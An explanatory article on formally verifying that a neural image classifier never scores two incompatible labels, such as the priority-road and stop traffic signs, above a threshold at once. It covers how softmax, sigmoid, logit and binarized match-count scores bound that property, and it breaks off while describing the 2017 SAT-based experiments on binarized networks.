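# Verifying that an image classifier never scores two incompatible labels high at once

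## Scores, thresholds and labels that exclude each other

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and gives a score to every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Engineers usually judge a classifier by how often its answer is right, but the scores can be faulty even when the answer is right. One such fault is giving high scores to two labels that cannot both be true of the same object. The fault occurs when both scores are above a chosen threshold, a condition that can be written as two inequalities on the network's outputs. A verifier, a program that analyses the network's arithmetic instead of running it on sample pictures, can therefore search for a picture that produces the fault or prove that none exists.

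Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), asked whether a network could score one image highly as both a priority road sign and a stop sign, two labels that exclude each other. They used images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public dataset that many research groups use to train sign classifiers. To compile it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video while driving on German roads by day in 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They discarded every physical sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs, then kept 30 images of each remaining sign, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. The classes are numbered 0 to 42. A list of the class names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has priority road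 at 12, yield at 13 and stop at 14.

Two labels are incompatible if they cannot both be true of the same object, as with labels 12 (priority road) and 14 (stop). A priority road sign, a yellow diamond with a white border, gives drivers right of way at the junctions ahead until a further sign ends it. A stop sign, a red octagon, requires drivers to halt at the line and give way before going on. The two signs differ in shape and colour, and their instructions for the same junction contradict each other, so no single sign is both. A post can carry several signs, but the dataset page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum specifies that every image contains one traffic sign, and each training image has one class number.

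By that standard, every pair of the 43 labels is incompatible, which makes 903 pairs. Priority road and stop stand out because one means "drive on" and the other means "halt". Nothing in the network represents this pair as special, or even as incompatible, so a person has to give the verifier that information.

### The scores of one picture

A classifier's output can take several forms, and the word "score" is ambiguous until one says which form is meant. The logit of a label is the raw real number that the last layer computes for it. It can be negative and has no upper limit of its own. Most classifiers convert the logits into values between 0 and 1, and there are two common ways to do so. Write z_i for the logit of label i. Then

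softmax value of label i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_42))

sigmoid value of label i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

The denominator of the softmax value contains all 43 logits, so the softmax values of all labels sum to 1, and one label can gain only what others lose. The sigmoid value depends on the label's own logit alone, and the sigmoid values need not sum to anything in particular. (Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, have a further kind of score, an integer called the match count.)

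The following numbers are invented for illustration. They belong to one picture of a stop sign.

| Label | Logit | Softmax value | Sigmoid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, stop | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 12, priority road | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 13, yield | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| each of the other 40 labels | −4.0 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

Both conversions preserve the order of the logits, so the classifier correctly answers "stop" in every column. If a score must reach a threshold τ of 0.6 to count as high, only "stop" is high under softmax, but both "stop" and "priority road" are high under sigmoid, although the picture and the logits are the same. A report that a classifier "never scores both labels above 0.6" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of score. For some kinds, the formula for the score can by itself determine whether the claim is true.

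The claim must also specify which pictures it covers. These pictures form the input set, which the verifier searches. The verifier treats each picture as a list of numbers. For example, a GTSRB classifier in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) takes colour pictures of 30 by 30 pixels, so each picture is a list of 30 × 30 × 3 = 2,700 numbers. The input set might let each number vary anywhere from 0 to 255, or it might keep each one close to its value in a particular photograph.

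### The risk property and its three answers

With these parts in place the fault takes one line:

there is an x in the input set with score_12(x) ≥ τ and score_14(x) ≥ τ.

"Two incompatible labels both score high" is an output-threshold property, meaning that apart from the choice of input set, it consists only of inequalities between output scores and fixed numbers. It is also a risk property, because it describes the fault rather than the desired behaviour. Cheng and colleagues define a risk property more broadly, as any undesired relation between a network's input and output, and ask whether some input makes the relation hold.

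The verifier can return three answers. "Satisfiable" means that some picture in the input set produces both high scores. The picture it found is a counterexample to the claim that the classifier never scores both labels high. "Unsatisfiable" means that no picture in the input set produces both high scores. "Unknown" means that the verifier stopped before reaching either conclusion, usually because it ran out of time.

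Here "satisfiable" is the bad answer, because the query describes a fault. This convention is common in the field, although authors differ in how they word the property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write down the behaviour they want and have the verifier look for an input that violates it, while Cheng and colleagues write down the fault directly. The solver receives a query of the same form in both cases, and "unsatisfiable" is the answer to hope for. The annual competition for such tools sets this convention in its rules. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a specification defines a counterexample, so a tool proves the network correct by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

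Satisfiable answers are much easier to check than unsatisfiable ones. Anyone can run the counterexample through the network and read off the two scores, whereas an unsatisfiable answer depends on the whole search being sound. So when two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. The scoring also discourages guessing, because a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" earns none.

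For a given network, input set and threshold, either some picture in the set scores two incompatible labels above the threshold or none does. An "unknown" result means that the verifier did not determine which, and it depends on the tool and its time limit. That limit is often chosen for convenience. Postovan and Erașcu gave each of their 45 queries 480 seconds because the competition allowed six hours for the whole set. A timeout is not even weak evidence of safety, although the verifier searched and found no such picture.

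A good test result covers only the pictures in the test set. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) generated pictures of 50 km/h signs that a GTSRB classifier with 98.7 per cent test accuracy misclassified as 80 km/h. An unsatisfiable answer applies to every picture in the input set, which can hold more than 10^6500 pictures if they are 30-by-30 colour pictures with 256 levels per value.

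### Raising the threshold

Let F(τ) be the set of pictures in the input set whose scores for 12 and 14 are both at least τ. Raising the threshold can remove pictures from F but cannot add any, since two sigmoid values that are at least 0.6 are also at least 0.4. A picture that makes the property satisfiable at τ = 0.6 therefore makes it satisfiable at τ = 0.4 too, and a proof that F(0.6) is empty also proves that F(0.9) is empty. With sigmoid scores, the picture in the table belongs to F(τ) for every τ up to 0.88, the smaller of its two scores.

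Neither inference runs the other way. A counterexample at 0.4 leaves it open whether any picture reaches 0.6, and a proof at 0.9 is compatible with plenty of pictures that score 0.85 on both labels. A higher τ makes the property stricter, in the sense that fewer pictures satisfy it, and this makes the guarantee that comes from refuting it weaker. The strong results are counterexamples at high thresholds and proofs at low ones. (All this holds for one network, one input set and one kind of score. A proof about softmax values at 0.6 does not carry over to sigmoid values at 0.9.)

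Rounding errors matter here for the same reason. Computers evaluate networks with finite precision, and earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that such a tolerance changes the problem, since relaxing an unsatisfiable specification can make it satisfiable. For example, a picture whose two scores are both 0.59995 satisfies the threshold property at τ = 0.5999 but not at τ = 0.6. One tool may therefore prove the property unsatisfiable at 0.6 while another returns this picture, even though both have computed correctly. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that meets the output constraints only to within 0.0001 still earns its tool full points, but the organisers no longer use it to overrule another tool's proof.

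### How local robustness differs

Most work on verifying image classifiers is about whether small changes to a given picture can change its label, rather than whether two incompatible labels can both score high. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate.

Postovan and Erașcu's queries for GTSRB are an example of this. One of them concerns image number 1678, whose label is 38. Each of the image's 2,700 pixel values may change by up to 10, so a value of 24 can range from 14 to 34. A fault occurs if at least one of the other 42 scores is as large as the score of label 38. The output conditions compare scores with one another, not with a fixed number. The query requires a starting image and its label, but no information about which labels exclude each other.

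Local robustness doesn't imply the absence of two high scores, or vice versa. If every picture within the permitted distance of the stop sign in the table has nearly the same scores, the classifier answers "stop" for all of them and is locally robust there. But with sigmoid values and τ = 0.6, every one of those pictures is a counterexample to the claim about labels 12 and 14. Conversely, a tiny change might turn "stop" into "yield" while the score for priority road stays near zero. Robustness then fails, but the risk property remains unsatisfied because labels 12 and 14 don't both score high.

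We can ask both questions about the pictures close to image 1678, checking whether any gets two high scores and whether any gets a changed label. But the risk property also makes sense for an input set with no photograph at its centre and no correct label, because it concerns only whether the scores contradict each other.

### A score limit in aircraft collision avoidance

Properties that bound a score by a fixed number also appear outside road-sign recognition. One of the best-known verification problems concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take the distance between the drone and an approaching aircraft, the intruder, along with their angles and speeds, and score five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that the drone can hold its course, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The scores are raw outputs, not converted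 to values between 0 and 1, and the lowest score marks the best advisory.

The first rule that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is far away and slow. The input set contains all situations in which the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. For every input in this set, the score of "clear of conflict" should be at most 1,500. The corresponding risk property is that there is an x in the set for which the score exceeds 1,500. This property is constructed in the same way as the road-sign property, except that it has one inequality on the outputs instead of two, and a high score means a poor rating instead of a confident label.

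There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Katz and colleagues proved the risk property unsatisfiable for 41 of them, in a total of about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. MathWorks' 2026 worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, reports a proof for all 45. The four networks that timed out therefore did not have the fault, but this could not have been inferred from the timeouts.

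The newer example turns a threshold check into a comparison of labels, because the MathWorks tool it uses could check only whether one label always scores highest. The example first multiplies all scores by −1, so that the highest score is the best and the rule becomes "not less than −1,500". It then adds a small layer with two outputs. The first is always zero and acts as a label with a fixed score, which stands in for the threshold. The second is the "clear of conflict" score plus 1,500. The rule holds if the second output is higher than the first throughout the input set.

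Katz and colleagues' second rule uses the same input set but compares the scores with one another, requiring that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five. They found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but afterwards judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A violation is a problem only if breaking the rule is a real fault, which was debatable for "clear of conflict". It is less debatable for priority road and stop, since both labels cannot be correct for a picture of a single sign.

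## When two labels can both score high

The formula that turns a network's last layer into scores can by itself prevent two incompatible labels from both scoring high. In that case the correct answer is "unsatisfiable" even before the network is trained, and users learn nothing from running a verifier. The output-layer limit is the largest threshold that two labels could both reach, given only the form and weights of the last layer. Above this limit the answer is always "unsatisfiable", so the rest of the network affects the answer only below it. Each kind of score has its own limit. The derivations and worked numbers below are arithmetic from the formulas, not published results, except where a source is named.

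### Softmax values above one half

Softmax values are never negative and always sum to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists both facts among the basic constraints a verifier can use. If k labels each score at least τ, their scores add up to at least kτ and at most 1, so kτ ≤ 1. Two labels can both reach τ only if τ is at most 0.5, three only if it is at most 1/3, and ten only if it is at most 0.1.

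Whether two labels can both score exactly 0.5 depends on the arithmetic. Both reach 0.5 only if the other 41 labels score 0. The exponential of a finite logit is always positive, so in exact arithmetic the two scores can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never both reach it. On a computer, rounding can bring both to 0.5. If labels 12 and 14 tie and every other logit is 25 lower, the other 41 terms add about 6 × 10^-10 to a sum of 2. Single-precision arithmetic drops an amount that small, and both scores come out as 0.5.

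A proof at τ = 0.6 therefore holds for every network with a softmax output, including one with random weights and one that answers "stop" to every picture, so it gives no information about the network being checked. The mistake is easy to make because most people would call 0.6 or 0.9 a high probability, and such thresholds are sensible for a single label. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, used thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 in one set of experiments, but their property concerns only the highest softmax value. Whenever that value exceeds the threshold, every sufficiently similar input must get the same label. They also prove that a label's softmax value is at most the sigmoid of the difference between its logit and the largest other logit. For at least one of any two labels, this difference is zero or negative,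 and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the bound also shows that two labels cannot both score above 0.5.

The limit applies to any score that is a share of a total. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, worked with networks built from logic gates, in which each label has a block of output bits. They define confidence as the number of ones in the winning block divided by the number of ones in all blocks. If every label gets a score in this way, the shares sum to 1 and two of them cannot both exceed one half. (They can both equal it, since a block of bits, unlike an exponential, can contribute exactly zero.)

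Kresse and colleagues also guarded against another kind of empty proof. They searched for the lowest confidence threshold above which similar inputs always get the same label. This rule holds trivially if no input reaches the threshold, so they used the solver to look for one that does. On the Adult dataset of census records, no such input existed when the numerical entries could change by four or five steps. Kresse and colleagues note that Athavale and colleagues had not made this check.

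The road-sign property needs a similar precaution, even at thresholds below the output-layer limit. If label 14 never reaches 0.4 on any picture in the input set, then no picture scores 0.4 on both labels, and the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable". But the property then holds because the classifier never gives "stop" a high score, which is itself a fault. Two extra queries can detect this kind of fault by checking whether label 12 and label 14 can each reach τ when the other label's score is unconstrained.

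### Softmax values below one half

When the threshold τ is below 0.5, whether two labels can both reach it depends on the network. If labels 12 and 14 both score at least τ, the other 41 labels share at most 1 − 2τ. That is less than τ whenever τ is above 1/3, so labels 12 and 14 must then be the two highest. At τ = 0.4, for example, the other labels share at most 0.2.

If labels 12 and 14 both have softmax values of at least 0.4, their logits differ by at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Neither value can exceed 0.6, so their ratio is at most 1.5, and this ratio equals exp(z_12 − z_14) because the softmax denominators cancel. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound by considering a single label. It proves that a label's confidence stays below b per cent if its logit is less than the largest other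 logit plus δ, where δ = −ln(100/b − 1). At 40 per cent, δ is −0.41, so a label with at least that confidence has a logit at most 0.41 below the largest other logit. At 90 per cent, δ is ln 9, or about 2.2, so two labels cannot both reach that confidence, because each logit would have to exceed the other by at least 2.2.

A close pair of logits is not enough, because the rest must also be low. Suppose that labels 12 and 14 tie and that the other 41 logits are all equal and lie g below them. Each of the two labels then has the softmax value

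1 / (2 + 41 · exp(−g)).

For this to be at least 0.4, 41 · exp(−g) can be at most 0.5, so exp(g) must be at least 82 and g at least ln 82, about 4.4. If a single third label takes all the remaining probability, the required gap falls to ln 2, about 0.7. The required gap grows quickly as the threshold approaches 0.5.

| Threshold τ | Most that the other 41 labels can share | Largest difference between the two logits | Smallest gap g to the rest, if the two tie and the rest are equal |
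|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 3.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 4.41 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.22 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 6.91 |

The stop-sign picture with logits 3.0 and 2.0 fails at 0.4 because those two numbers are too far apart.

A counterexample at τ = 0.4 is thus a near-tie between two labels, with low scores for all the others. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes similar probabilities for two classes as uncertainty between them, even though picking the highest score still selects one. It would be wrong to report that the classifier confidently labels such a picture as both signs. The near-tie may still matter on the road, since a car that acts on the top label could switch between driving on and stopping after a very small change in the picture.

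With only two labels, even this question is uninformative. The softmax value is then the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. Suppose every pixel in the input set can vary continuously within fixed bounds, and the network answers "priority road" for one picture in the set and "stop" for another. As the first picture is gradually blended into the second, the difference between the logits changes sign, so at some point it is zero and both labels score exactly 0.5. The property is therefore satisfiable at every threshold up to 0.5 for every continuous network that ever gives both answers, and finding the counterexample is no more informative than the proof at 0.6 was. With 43 labels, the blend may pass through pictures on which "yield" scores far above both. "Priority road" and "stop" then tie at a low value, and whether they can tie at a high one depends on the network.

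### Sigmoid values

A sigmoid value depends on one logit, and it rises with that logit, so a threshold on the one converts exactly into a threshold on the other:

sigmoid value of label i ≥ τ if and only if z_i ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

For a label to score at least τ = 0.6, its logit must be at least 0.41. The minimum is ln 9 (about 2.2) for τ = 0.9 and 4.6 for τ = 0.99. The fault at τ = 0.9 is therefore two linear conditions on the raw outputs, z_12 ≥ 2.2 and z_14 ≥ 2.2, and the verifier avoids the exponential it would have to handle for softmax. The scoring function allows both labels to score 0.99, or both 0.01, so a proof that they never both reach 0.9 is real information about the network.

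The weights of the last layer can also make some combinations of labels impossible, though they rarely do so for a pair. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, studied last layers that compute the logits from fewer numbers (features) than there are labels. They count a label as on if its logit is positive, which means a sigmoid value above 0.5. With three labels, two features and no constant terms, only six of the eight on-off combinations can occur, whatever the weights. In a medical coding network with 8,921 labels and 50 features, they found a combination of seven codes that appeared in the data but that the network could not output for any input.

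Each of these impossible combinations fixes every label as on or off, whereas the road-sign property fixes two labels and leaves the other 41 free. If the weight vectors of labels 12 and 14 do not lie on one line, any pair of logits for the two labels can be produced by some set of features. If the vectors point in opposite directions and there are no constant terms, the two logits have opposite signs or are both zero, so at most one sigmoid value can exceed 0.5.

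A more practical case arises in networks that use ReLU, as many do. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the features reaching the last layer are never negative. Suppose that for every feature the weights of labels 12 and 14 sum to zero or less, and that the constant terms are zero. Then z_12 + z_14 is at most zero on every picture, and again the two sigmoid values cannot both exceed 0.5. An engineer could impose this condition on a pair of labels during training and obtain the guarantee without any search, although it might reduce accuracy.

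Designers choose sigmoid scores when several labels can be true at once. A medical report can need a dozen codes, and a photograph can show both a beach and a dog. Grivas and colleagues describe the sigmoid layer as the default for such multi-label tasks in scikit-learn and Keras, two widely used programming libraries. Object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label each box, use sigmoid scores too. In *YOLOv3*, a version of the YOLO detector, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, because softmax assumes exactly one class per box and some datasets have overlapping labels such as "woman" and "person". A detector must also cope with boxes that contain no object, where sigmoid scores can all be low but softmax scores still sum to 1.

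The practice continues in current YOLO models. The code reference that Ultralytics, the company that develops them, publishes for its detection models shows a sigmoid applied to the class scores. Its YOLO26 model for classifying whole images uses softmax instead. Both models report scores between 0 and 1, but softmax scores sum to 1, so two labels can't both score above 0.9. At that threshold, the two-label property needs to be verified only for the detector.

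Training discourages contradictions, but only one label at a time. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026), which applies YOLO to photographs of insect nests, describes the usual loss, binary cross-entropy. Each label has a target of 1 if the object belongs to that class and 0 otherwise, and the loss adds up the errors. Training on a picture of a stop sign therefore lowers the score of "priority road" for that picture. No term in the loss depends on the two labels' scores together, and the loss is computed only on pictures in the training set.

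Image classifiers do sometimes score several labels high when only one is correct. *SIDE* (2025), a method for building interpretable image classifiers, replaces softmax with sigmoids so that class scores become "independent and globally meaningful, rather than relative". On one picture of a snake, the sigmoid values were spread over five kinds of snake that share visible features, although these labels exclude each other as strictly as road signs do. The paper counts this as an advantage for interpretation, but it also introduces a measure of how often the correct label is the only active one. Under that measure, a picture with several active labels counts as a failure even if the correct label is among them.

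### Logits and temperature

Wei and colleagues observed in 2023 that most verification work had checked properties of the logits, the outputs before softmax. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains that softmax can be dropped when searching for a small change that alters the label, because it preserves the order of the logits. But a threshold on a softmax value can't be replaced by a threshold on a single logit, because the softmax value depends on all the logits.

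For two labels there is no output-layer limit on logits, apart from the special weight patterns described for sigmoids. What is missing is a reason to call any particular number high. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) points out that a softmax classifier for K classes has only K − 1 natural parameters, the logarithms of the ratios between each class's probability and that of a reference class. Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of these ratios. Consider three pictures:

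| Logits of labels 12 and 14 | Logit of each other label | Softmax value of 12 and of 14 | Sigmoid value of 12 and of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5 | 0.50 | 0.9997 |
| −3 | −16 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.9997 |

If the network was trained with softmax, its training did not favour the first row over the second, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. A logit threshold of 5 still separates the two rows, and it accepts the third, where all 43 labels score the same and the picture has no particular connection with either sign. Subtracting the average of the 43 logits from each of them removes the constant. The two signs' centred scores are then about 12.4 in the first two rows and zero in the third. Centred scores are still linear in the outputs, so a verifier can handle them as easily as the original logits.

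The threshold for "stop" can be set at the centred score that 95 per cent of correctly labelled stop sign photographs exceed, and the threshold for "priority road" can be set the same way. A counterexample is then a picture that scores as high on "stop" as ordinary stop signs do and as high on "priority road" as ordinary priority road signs do. If the network was trained with sigmoids, the logits need no centring, because a logit of zero already corresponds to a sigmoid value of 0.5 and the conversion formula gives any other threshold. Afzal and colleagues faced a similar choice when they adapted an earlier robustness property, which required the winning label's logit to stay above a fixed value. They replaced the logit with softmax confidence, which ranges from 0 to 100 per cent.

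Rescaling also changes the scores without changing any answer, because the labels stay in the same order. Engineers often divide all logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before converting them, usually to bring the scores closer to the rate at which the answers are right. A logit threshold of 5 then becomes 5/T. Sigmoid thresholds also convert exactly. A logit of ln 9 gives 0.9 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2, so the same pictures violate the property at a threshold of 0.9 before rescaling and 0.75 afterwards. A threshold of 0.5 does not change.

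For softmax, no formula converts a score threshold at one temperature into an equivalent threshold at another. Suppose labels 12 and 14 both score 0.4 on two pictures at T = 1. On the first picture, a single third label has the remaining 0.2, and on the second, 41 labels share it equally. At T = 2, labels 12 and 14 score 0.37 each on the first picture and 0.15 each on the second, so any threshold between 0.15 and 0.37 separates two pictures on which the pair scored the same at T = 1. Two labels cannot both score above 0.5 at any temperature, but a softmax result for a threshold between 0 and 0.5 applies only to the temperature at which it was computed.

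A high temperature can hide the fault. As T grows, sigmoid values approach 0.5 and softmax values approach 1/43, or about 0.02. Suppose all logits lie between −20 and 20 for every picture in the input set. At T = 10, no sigmoid value exceeds about 0.88, so the sigmoid property at 0.9 is unsatisfiable. The softmax property at 0.4 is also unsatisfiable, because two labels cannot both score above about 0.36. The classifier still gives the same answers as before, including on pictures where both labels had a sigmoid value of 0.99. A claim about sigmoid or softmax thresholds should therefore include the temperature.

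### Match counts

In a binarized network, each label has a row of n binary weights, and the last hidden layer produces n binary values, the hidden vector. A label's match count is the number of positions at which its weights agree with the hidden vector, which Cheng and colleagues compute by comparing the two bit by bit. The count is a whole number between 0 and n, so unlike a logit it has a fixed scale, and one can write a threshold as a share of n.

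Suppose that the weight rows of labels 12 and 14 differ in d of the n positions. At each of these d positions the hidden value agrees with exactly one of the two labels, so together they add exactly d to the sum of the two counts. At each of the other n − d positions it agrees with both labels or with neither and adds 2 or 0. Hence

count_12 + count_14 ≤ d + 2(n − d) = 2n − d.

If both counts are at least τn, then 2τn ≤ 2n − d, and so τ ≤ 1 − d/(2n).

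With n = 100 and d = 50 the limit is 75 per cent. A hidden vector reaches it by agreeing with both labels at the 50 shared positions and splitting the other 50 evenly, which gives 50 + 25 = 75 matches for each label. Two identical rows (d = 0) would allow 100 per cent, and two opposite rows (d = n) only 50 per cent. (If d is odd, the even split is impossible and the smaller count falls half a match short of the formula.)

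Anyone with the weights can calculate this limit for all 903 pairs of traffic signs almost instantly by counting differing bits. If the threshold is above the limit, the fault is impossible, even with random weights in all the other layers. A proof at such a threshold still carries some information, unlike a softmax proof at 0.6, because it depends on how far apart training has pushed the two rows. If the threshold is below the limit, some possible hidden vector gives both labels high counts, and the verifier has to check whether any image produces it.

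A count of half the n positions is neutral, and only counts well above half are evidence for a label. A count of 60 out of 100 is therefore just 10 above neutral. A hidden vector unrelated to a label matches the label's weights at about half the positions, as two rows of coin tosses would, and the average count over all possible hidden vectors is exactly n/2. The network's arithmetic has the same midpoint. Cheng and colleagues also write the binary values as +1 and −1, which turns a count c into the sum 2c − n, and this sum is zero when c is n/2. In the hidden layers, a neuron switches on when its count reaches half.

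If the hidden values were coin tosses, the count would have a standard deviation of √n/2, which is 5 when n = 100. A count of 60 is then two standard deviations above neutral, and a count of 30 is four below. If the rows of two labels differ in 50 of 100 positions, a random hidden vector brings both counts to 50 or more about 29 per cent of the time. Fewer than one in 10,000 random vectors would fail to bring both to 30, so a counterexample at 30 per cent, one of the thresholds in the 2017 test, is almost no evidence of a contradiction. Thresholds above 50 per cent also become stricter as the layer widens. With n = 1,000, a count of 60 per cent is more than six standard deviations above neutral. Training makes the values in real hidden vectors depend on one another, but the comparison with coin tosses still shows which thresholds require any resemblance to a label.

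The limits for two labels, and the sense in which each kind of score can be high, are as follows.

| Kind of score | Output-layer limit | What "high" means |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax value | 0.5, which exact values approach but never reach if there are more than two labels | A large share of a fixed total; above 1/3, the two labels outscore all others |
| Sigmoid value | None, unless the two labels' weights oppose each other | The label's own logit is well above zero, whatever the other labels score |
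| Logit | None, with the same exception | Nothing by itself; the threshold needs a reference, such as the scores of real pictures of the sign |
| Match count, as a share of n | 1 − d/(2n), where d is the number of positions at which the weights differ | Clearly more agreement than the 50 per cent that an unrelated hidden vector gives |

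## The 2017 test on binarized networks

Cheng and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria in Munich, posed the two-label question for priority road and stop in a study that was mainly about making verification faster. They wanted to verify classifiers for embedded devices, which have little power and memory. Binarized networks suit such devices because a chip can run them with operations on single bits. They also suit verification because they are very close to digital circuits, in that they receive bits, pass bits from layer to layer and compare whole-number counts. Chip designers already had mature tools for proving that a circuit never produces a forbidden output, so the researchers turned the classifier into a circuit and applied those tools to it.

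A network with 1,000 binary inputs has 2^1000 possible input combinations (a number with 302 digits), too many to test one at a time.

### One neuron

A neuron in a binarized network compares each input with its weight and counts the matches. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has five inputs. Four come from the previous layer, and the fifth, the bias, is always +1, so its weight shifts the result in one direction.

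| | Bias | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming value | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weight | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Agreement | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Multiplying each value by its weight gives +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so the five products add to 3 − 2 = 1. The sum is not negative, so the neuron outputs +1. A circuit can get the same result without signed arithmetic. It represents −1 as 0, compares the two rows bit by bit, counts three agreements and checks that the count is at least 3, which is half of five rounded up. The two methods always match because c agreements among n positions give a signed sum of 2c − n, which is at least zero exactly when c is at least n/2.

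Hidden neurons pass on only the outcome of this comparison, so a neuron with three agreements and a neuron with five output the same bit. The last layer omits the comparison. Each of its neurons corresponds to one label, and the neuron's number of agreements is that label's match count.

### From the network to a yes-or-no formula

The method starts with a trained network and a risk property, and takes six steps:

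1. Turn every neuron into a small circuit. All these circuits have the same structure and differ only in their weights and biases.
2. Wire them together in the same way as the network, which gives one large circuit from the picture's bits to the match counts.
3. Build a circuit for the risk property. It receives the picture and the network's outputs, and returns 1 if both match counts reach the threshold and 0 otherwise.
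4. Join the two circuits. The result, which circuit designers call a miter, has a single output bit, and this bit should always be 0.
5. Translate the joined circuit into a formula of Boolean logic, in which every variable is either true or false.
6. Give the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of the variables that make a formula true.

The translation in step 5 can proceed gate by gate. Three conditions fully describe an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c: "a or not c", "b or not c", and "c or not a or not b". The whole formula requires all such conditions to hold and the final output to be 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the values on the input wires are the counterexample picture. Every quantity is a bit or a whole number, so the formula matches the network exactly, and rounding errors can't lead two correct tools to different answers.

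The researchers wrote a program that translates a network from Neon, Intel Nervana's deep-learning framework, into Verilog, a hardware description language. Two existing tools, Yosys and ABC, turn the Verilog into a formula, which an existing solver, Cryptominisat5, tries to solve using 16 threads. The experiments ran on a rented Google machine with 18 processor cores and 250 GB of memory.

### Why no method is fast on every network

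Cheng and colleagues prove that verifying binarized networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because checking a given counterexample is quick. It is also at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard logic problem made of clauses that each list three conditions, at least one of which must hold.

The proof turns each clause into a neuron. With +1 for true and −1 for false, the clause "x_3 or not x_5 or x_6" becomes the sum

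−x_3 + x_5 − x_6 − x_7 − 1,

where x_7 is an extra input that must be +1. If all three conditions fail, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1. If at least one holds, the sum is at most 1 − 2 = −1 and the neuron outputs −1. An input that makes every neuron output −1 is therefore a solution of the logic problem. (The risk property as printed requires this only *if* the extra input is +1, so any input with −1 there satisfies it trivially. The proof works if both conditions must hold together.)

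The risk property in this proof concerns a whole layer of neurons, but checking two-label thresholds is no easier in the worst case. One can add a last layer that gives two labels the weight −1 for every neuron. Both labels then reach a match count of 100 per cent exactly when every neuron outputs −1.

No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a time that grows moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is also NP-complete, so binarizing a network doesn't remove the worst case. But the worst case is a poor guide to how long a solver will need on a particular trained network, and the only way to find out is to run it.

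### Sharing the counting

The simple translation failed on the networks the researchers were interested in, which had thousands of inputs and hidden neurons. They addressed this with factoring, which removes repeated work. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so if two of them have the same weights at certain positions, they have the same number of agreements there. The circuit can count those agreements once and use the result for both neurons.

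A factoring is a group of neurons and a set of positions at which all their weights are the same. For g neurons and p positions, it saves (g − 1) · p comparisons. In the paper's example, neurons 1 and 2 share their weights at two positions, and neurons 2 and 3 share theirs at four others, so the circuit saves 2 + 4 = 6 comparisons. Factoring depends on the weights being binary, because at least two of any three binary weights are equal, while two real-valued weights almost never are.

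Finding the best factoring is itself NP-hard, and Cheng and colleagues show that even a guaranteed close approximation is probably out of reach. Their program therefore uses a quick heuristic, going through the neurons one by one and choosing the factoring that saves the most among the weights not yet in use. For large layers, it first divides the neurons and their weight rows into smaller regions that it can process in parallel. A poor choice of factorings makes the formula longer than necessary but never changes the answer, because the shared counts are exact.

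### Thirteen queries

The experiments used three networks, each with three hidden layers. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of greyscale images. It had 784 inputs, one bit for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The other two classified traffic signs and had 2,352 inputs each, three bits for each of 784 pixels. One had 500 neurons in each hidden layer, and the other had 1,000. If all layers were fully connected, the three networks had about 99,000, 1.7 million and 4.4 million weights.

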